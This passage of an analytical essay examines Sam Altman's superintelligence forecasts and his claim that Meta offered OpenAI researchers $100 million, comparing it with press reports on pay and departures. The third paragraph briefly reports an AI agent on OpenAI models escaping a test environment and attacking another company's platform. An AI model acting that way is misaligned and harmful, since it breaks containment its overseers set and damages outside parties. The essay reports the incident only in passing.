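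Altman could reply that the essay puts safety first. He proposed that the world should solve the alignment problem before it concentrates on making superintelligence cheap and widely available. Solving it would mean developers could guarantee that AI systems act towards what people collectively want over the long term. These priorities are sensible, and they show that he didn't think a good outcome would simply happen. But he didn't explain how anyone would solve alignment, or what OpenAI would do if superintelligence were ready before that.

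His example of misalignment was social media, where algorithms keep people scrolling against their own long-term wishes. Mowshowitz thought this made the problem look too easy. Those algorithms do what the companies want, and the companies know how to build feeds that would serve users better, but developers may not know how to make a superintelligence do what anyone wants. Mowshowitz has the stronger case here. Altman's gentle transition depends on solving alignment, but the essay gives no idea how likely that is, so readers can't judge how likely the transition is.

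A year later Altman thought the transition was under way. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on the podcast *Relentless* in July 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. The word usually refers to a point at which machine intelligence overtakes people and progress becomes impossible to predict. A few days earlier, an AI agent running on OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked another company's platform. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, doubted that the singularity had arrived, because AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. In Altman's version, the change begins while people are still in control and life seems normal. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that almost any new ability could then count as a sign that it has started, and that normal life couldn't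 count as evidence against it.

Altman still expected the result to be "hugely positive". But by September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released Astra, he sounded less relaxed than he had with his brother. He told Axios in *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) that the next generation of models was "going to be sobering for everybody".

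## The claim that Meta offered OpenAI staff $100 million

Altman's claim about Meta should be easier to check than his forecasts, because it describes job offers that people at both companies had already seen. But the offers were confidential, and most of the people who have discussed them had a reason to make them sound bigger or smaller.

After Meta's Llama 4 language models got a lukewarm reception in April 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, for advice. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) recounts that Wang followed the call with a long memo. He recommended "talent density", which meant hiring a small number of very good people, and a willingness to start from scratch. In June, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake, according to *Meta Is Trying to Poach OpenAI Employees With ‘Giant’ $100 Million Offers* (Shibu,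 2025). Wang was to help lead a new superintelligence team of about 50 people.

For *$100M AI Signing Bonuses*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler went back to the recording to check what Altman had said. About 22 and a half minutes in, Altman says that Meta had started making "these like giant offers to a lot of people on our team", which he describes as "like $100M signing bonuses, more than that comp per year". He says he is glad that "at least so far, none of our best people" have accepted.

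Altman made four separate claims, some much better supported than others: Meta made offers to many people at OpenAI, the offers included $100 million signing bonuses, the yearly pay was even higher, and none of OpenAI's best people had accepted by mid-June.

### Bonuses, yearly pay and packages

A signing bonus is a payment for joining a company. Yearly pay is what someone earns in a year, and a package is the total over several years. At a large technology company, much of yearly pay is usually stock, which employees receive gradually as it vests. Those who leave early usually lose whatever hasn't vested.

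Taken literally, Altman's words describe an offer of $100 million on joining and more than $100 million in each year after that, which would total over $500 million after four years. A package of $100 million spread evenly over four years would instead be $25 million a year, about what Meta paid its chief operating officer, Javier Olivan, its best-paid executive in 2024.

Siegler thinks Altman more likely meant that the bonus and yearly pay together exceeded $100 million. He also doubts that any company would pay $100 million upfront, because the recipient could leave as soon as they got a better offer.

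Ruoming Pang's time at Meta shows why the difference matters. Pang had led the team that built Apple's foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind its AI products. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* cites a Bloomberg report that Meta agreed to pay him $200 million over several years. Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team* reports that he left for OpenAI about seven months later. If Meta had spread the money evenly over four years, he would have earned about $29 million by then. Meta may have paid him more at the start, but he probably gave up most of the $200 million.

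### What Meta offered

On 10 June, a week before the podcast, The New York Times reported that Meta had offered packages worth seven to nine figures to dozens of researchers at companies such as OpenAI and Google. This is good evidence because the reporters can't have got it from the episode. The newspaper later reported that Meta had contacted more than 45 OpenAI researchers in June, that some received formal offers, and that at least one offer was as high as $100 million. Altman was right that Meta pursued a lot of his staff, but the reports don't show that many of them got offers that large.

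Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, answered Altman at a company meeting on 26 June. According to Shibu (2025), in *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*, he accused Altman of suggesting that Meta was doing this "for every single person". Altman had only said "a lot of people". Bosworth had a stronger objection to the word "bonus", saying that the offer was "all these different things" and that Meta paid a premium for a small number of leadership roles. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* cites Wired's account that he also told employees Meta had offered some new hires $100 million as total compensation, which comes close to confirming Altman's number.

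Bosworth was speaking to Meta employees, so he had good reason to make such offers sound rare. The median Meta employee earned $417,400 in 2024, and $100 million was about 240 times that.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that reports of packages worth up to $300 million over four years were false, and that people had misrepresented Meta's pay "all over the place". But Meta declined to discuss its recruits' pay with Axios, so it is hard to tell whether Stone was disputing the size of the packages or only how reporters described them.

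According to Siegler, The Information found that Meta was offering eight-figure cash signing bonuses (between $10 million and just under $100 million) as well as eight figures in stock each year. A $50 million bonus and $50 million in stock would total $100 million in the first year, and someone retelling that offer could easily describe the total as the bonus. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, a look back at the year, also mentions large cash bonuses, along with compensation for stock that recruits gave up by leaving their employers. So Altman was probably wrong about the size of the bonuses, but reports that there were no signing bonuses went too far.

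His claim about yearly pay has less support. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that some offers could exceed $100 million in the first year, but that total presumably included any bonus. The largest individual figures also concern people who did not work at OpenAI. Matt Deitke, a researcher, came from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025). Andrew Tulloch was a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab.

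| Offer | First year | Whole period | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's words, taken literally | Over $200 million | Over $500 million in four years | Altman, on the podcast |
| Meta's largest packages for researchers | Over $100 million | Up to $300 million in four years | Wired; Stone disputed the total |
| Matt Deitke | Up to $100 million | $250 million in four years | The New York Times |
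| Ruoming Pang | Tens of millions | $200 million in several years | Bloomberg |
| Andrew Tulloch, who refused | No figure | Up to $1.5 billion in at least six years | The Wall Street Journal; Stone disputed it |

Tulloch's $1.5 billion offer averages up to $250 million a year, but the maximum depended on top bonuses and an excellent stock price. He turned it down and joined Meta a few months later for an undisclosed amount, according to 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. But The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) presented the $1.5 billion as the package he joined with. Reporters similarly treated the podcast claim as an established fact when they repeated "$100 million signing bonuses".

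By August 2025 Altman had become more careful. He told CNBC about "crazy intense comp for a very small number of people" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Bosworth had said something similar in June.

Altman may have exaggerated on purpose. When someone on X suggested that he had named the figure so that anyone with a smaller offer would feel underpaid, Lucas Beyer, a researcher who was leaving OpenAI for Meta, replied that it was "a brilliant move". Siegler adds that the number could cause resentment among Meta's existing staff. Deliberate exaggeration is plausible, but Altman was also telling his own employees how much they might be worth elsewhere, which could cost OpenAI money. He may instead have repeated what a colleague told him.

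### The people who left

Altman didn't say who OpenAI's best people were, so nobody could check whether they had all stayed. But within ten days of the podcast at least eight OpenAI researchers had agreed to join Meta or were reported to be leaving for it. Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who had started OpenAI's Zurich office, went together. Trapit Bansal's move became public the next day, and Fortune (2025) then reported that Meta had hired Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren. Yu had led OpenAI's Perception team.

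Gerut (2025) reports in *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water* that Beyer called the idea that the Zurich researchers had received $100 million "fake news". Beyer would know the terms of his own contract, but Altman was talking about offers that people turned down. Meta could have offered more to someone who stayed at OpenAI than to Beyer, who left.

Zhao is the most difficult case for Altman. He co-authored the original ChatGPT research paper and was a key researcher on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In July Zuckerberg made him chief scientist of the new lab, which more than a dozen former OpenAI employees had joined in two months, according to Fortune (2025). Bansal had also worked on o1. Ten days after Altman told his brother that OpenAI had "cracked reasoning", both researchers were going to Meta.

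Altman's statement may have been true on the day he made it, since he said "so far". His later claim that Meta "had to go quite far down their list" may also be true, because Meta could have asked many other people first and still hired excellent researchers. But "none of our best people" was out of date almost immediately, unless he counted very few people among his best.

After the departures, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote to staff that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". He and Altman were talking to employees who had offers, and the company was "recalibrating comp", according to The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent*. Chen also said there were limits to what he would do to keep people.

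OpenAI's pay was already rising before Meta's campaign. Its stock-based compensation grew more than fivefold in 2024, to $4.4 billion, more than its revenue. Bosworth said OpenAI was also countering Meta's offers. Meta persisted, and in December Chen said it had tried to recruit half of his direct reports. According to Fortune (2025), he said Zuckerberg had cooked soup for researchers and delivered it himself.

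### Pay, mission and copying

Altman thought Meta's approach would harm its research even if people accepted the offers. TechRepublic's *Altman Slams Meta Over ‘Crazy’ $100M Poaching Offers to Top OpenAI Researchers* quotes him objecting to "a ton of upfront, guaranteed comp" as the reason to join. He said a company that focused on money and "not the work and not the mission" would not build a great culture. At OpenAI, he said, the mission came first, and the financial rewards would follow if the company achieved it.

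He didn't explain in detail how money harms a research group. Presumably people who join for money will leave for more of it, and colleagues who earn far less will resent them. Guaranteed pay could also help research, since someone who is rich can risk spending two years on an idea that may fail.

Altman's explanation of why people stayed also weakens the contrast between mission and money. In Quartz's *Sam Altman says Meta is dangling $100 million signing bonuses*, he says staff believed that OpenAI had a very good chance of achieving superintelligence "and may eventually be the more valuable company". For employees who own stock, the second belief is a financial reason to stay. OpenAI also wasn't asking them to sacrifice much. Quartz cites estimates that OpenAI's software engineers earned up to $1.34 million a year, compared with $658,000 for the same roles at Meta.

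The other half of Altman's argument was about copying. He said Meta was not "a company that's great at innovation" and compared its AI efforts to Google's attempt to enter social networking in Facebook's early days. Google had plenty of money and engineers, but it eventually shut down the public version of Google+. By the time a company has copied a rival's product, the rival may have moved ahead. Hiring the rival's researchers mainly for what they already know has the same weakness.

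In August, however, Altman told CNBC that companies were paying in the hope that a "medium-sized handful of people" could find the remaining ideas needed for superintelligence. On that view, Meta was paying people to make new discoveries rather than to copy existing work.

The case for Meta making such offers is mostly financial. Meta expects to spend between $130 billion and $145 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, and $100 million is less than a thousandth of that. A researcher who made that investment even 1% more productive would be worth over $1 billion. Altman was competing for the same researchers, so it suited him to tell them that Meta's money came with a bad culture.

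Events up to late 2026 partly support Altman. Meta had split the lab into four groups by August 2025, and it cut about 600 AI jobs in October. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist for 12 years, left in November after Meta asked him to report to Wang. "You don't tell a researcher what to do," he told the Financial Times. In 2026 Meta laid off a tenth of its workforce and moved 20 to 30% of its software engineers to data labelling with almost no notice, according to Gergely in *The Pulse*. This sounds like a poor culture, but the $100 million offers may not have caused it. LeCun objected to how Meta managed him rather than to what it paid, and Meta could have treated its engineers this way without hiring anyone for $100 million.

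Some of the expensive recruits also left quickly. *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (智东西, 2026) reports that Yu, like Pang, left, departing in August 2026 after 14 months to start a company. Tulloch announced his departure in September, less than a year after joining. But *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had waited until Meta launched its new AI assistant, Muse. Altman's argument wouldn't lead one to expect that of someone hired for money.

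OpenAI had the same problem despite its mission. The Next Web, citing Fortune, puts OpenAI's retention of researchers at 67%, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind. Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026) reported that three leaders of Stargate, OpenAI's huge data-centre project, left for Meta in April 2026.

Luke Metz moved even more often. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that he left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024, returned in January 2026 and joined Meta in August. Two colleagues returned to OpenAI with him. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that the departures from Thinking Machines had "more to do with money than otherwise". OpenAI evidently benefited from the financial motive that Altman had criticised Meta for relying on.

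Meanwhile, Meta's lab released Muse Spark, its first reasoning model, in April 2026. The Muse assistant followed in September and had more than 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks. In October, the lab released Muse Wonder, the first of its models that Meta calls "frontier-class". The downloads show that the assistant is popular, but neither they nor Meta's own label shows that the lab's research is original.

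Zuckerberg uses Muse to watch him practise mixed martial arts and coach him between rounds, but he told Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*, that he had done this with OpenClaw, an existing AI agent, before Muse worked. Meta was therefore entering a market that others had opened. But Muse is more than a copy of a chatbot, because Meta trained its models specifically to be personal agents, with particular attention to images and video.

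Altman was right that money would not make everyone stay, but he seems to have underestimated what Meta could do with people who stayed for only a year or so. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Wang, whose arrival began the campaign, was still Meta's AI chief in late November 2026.
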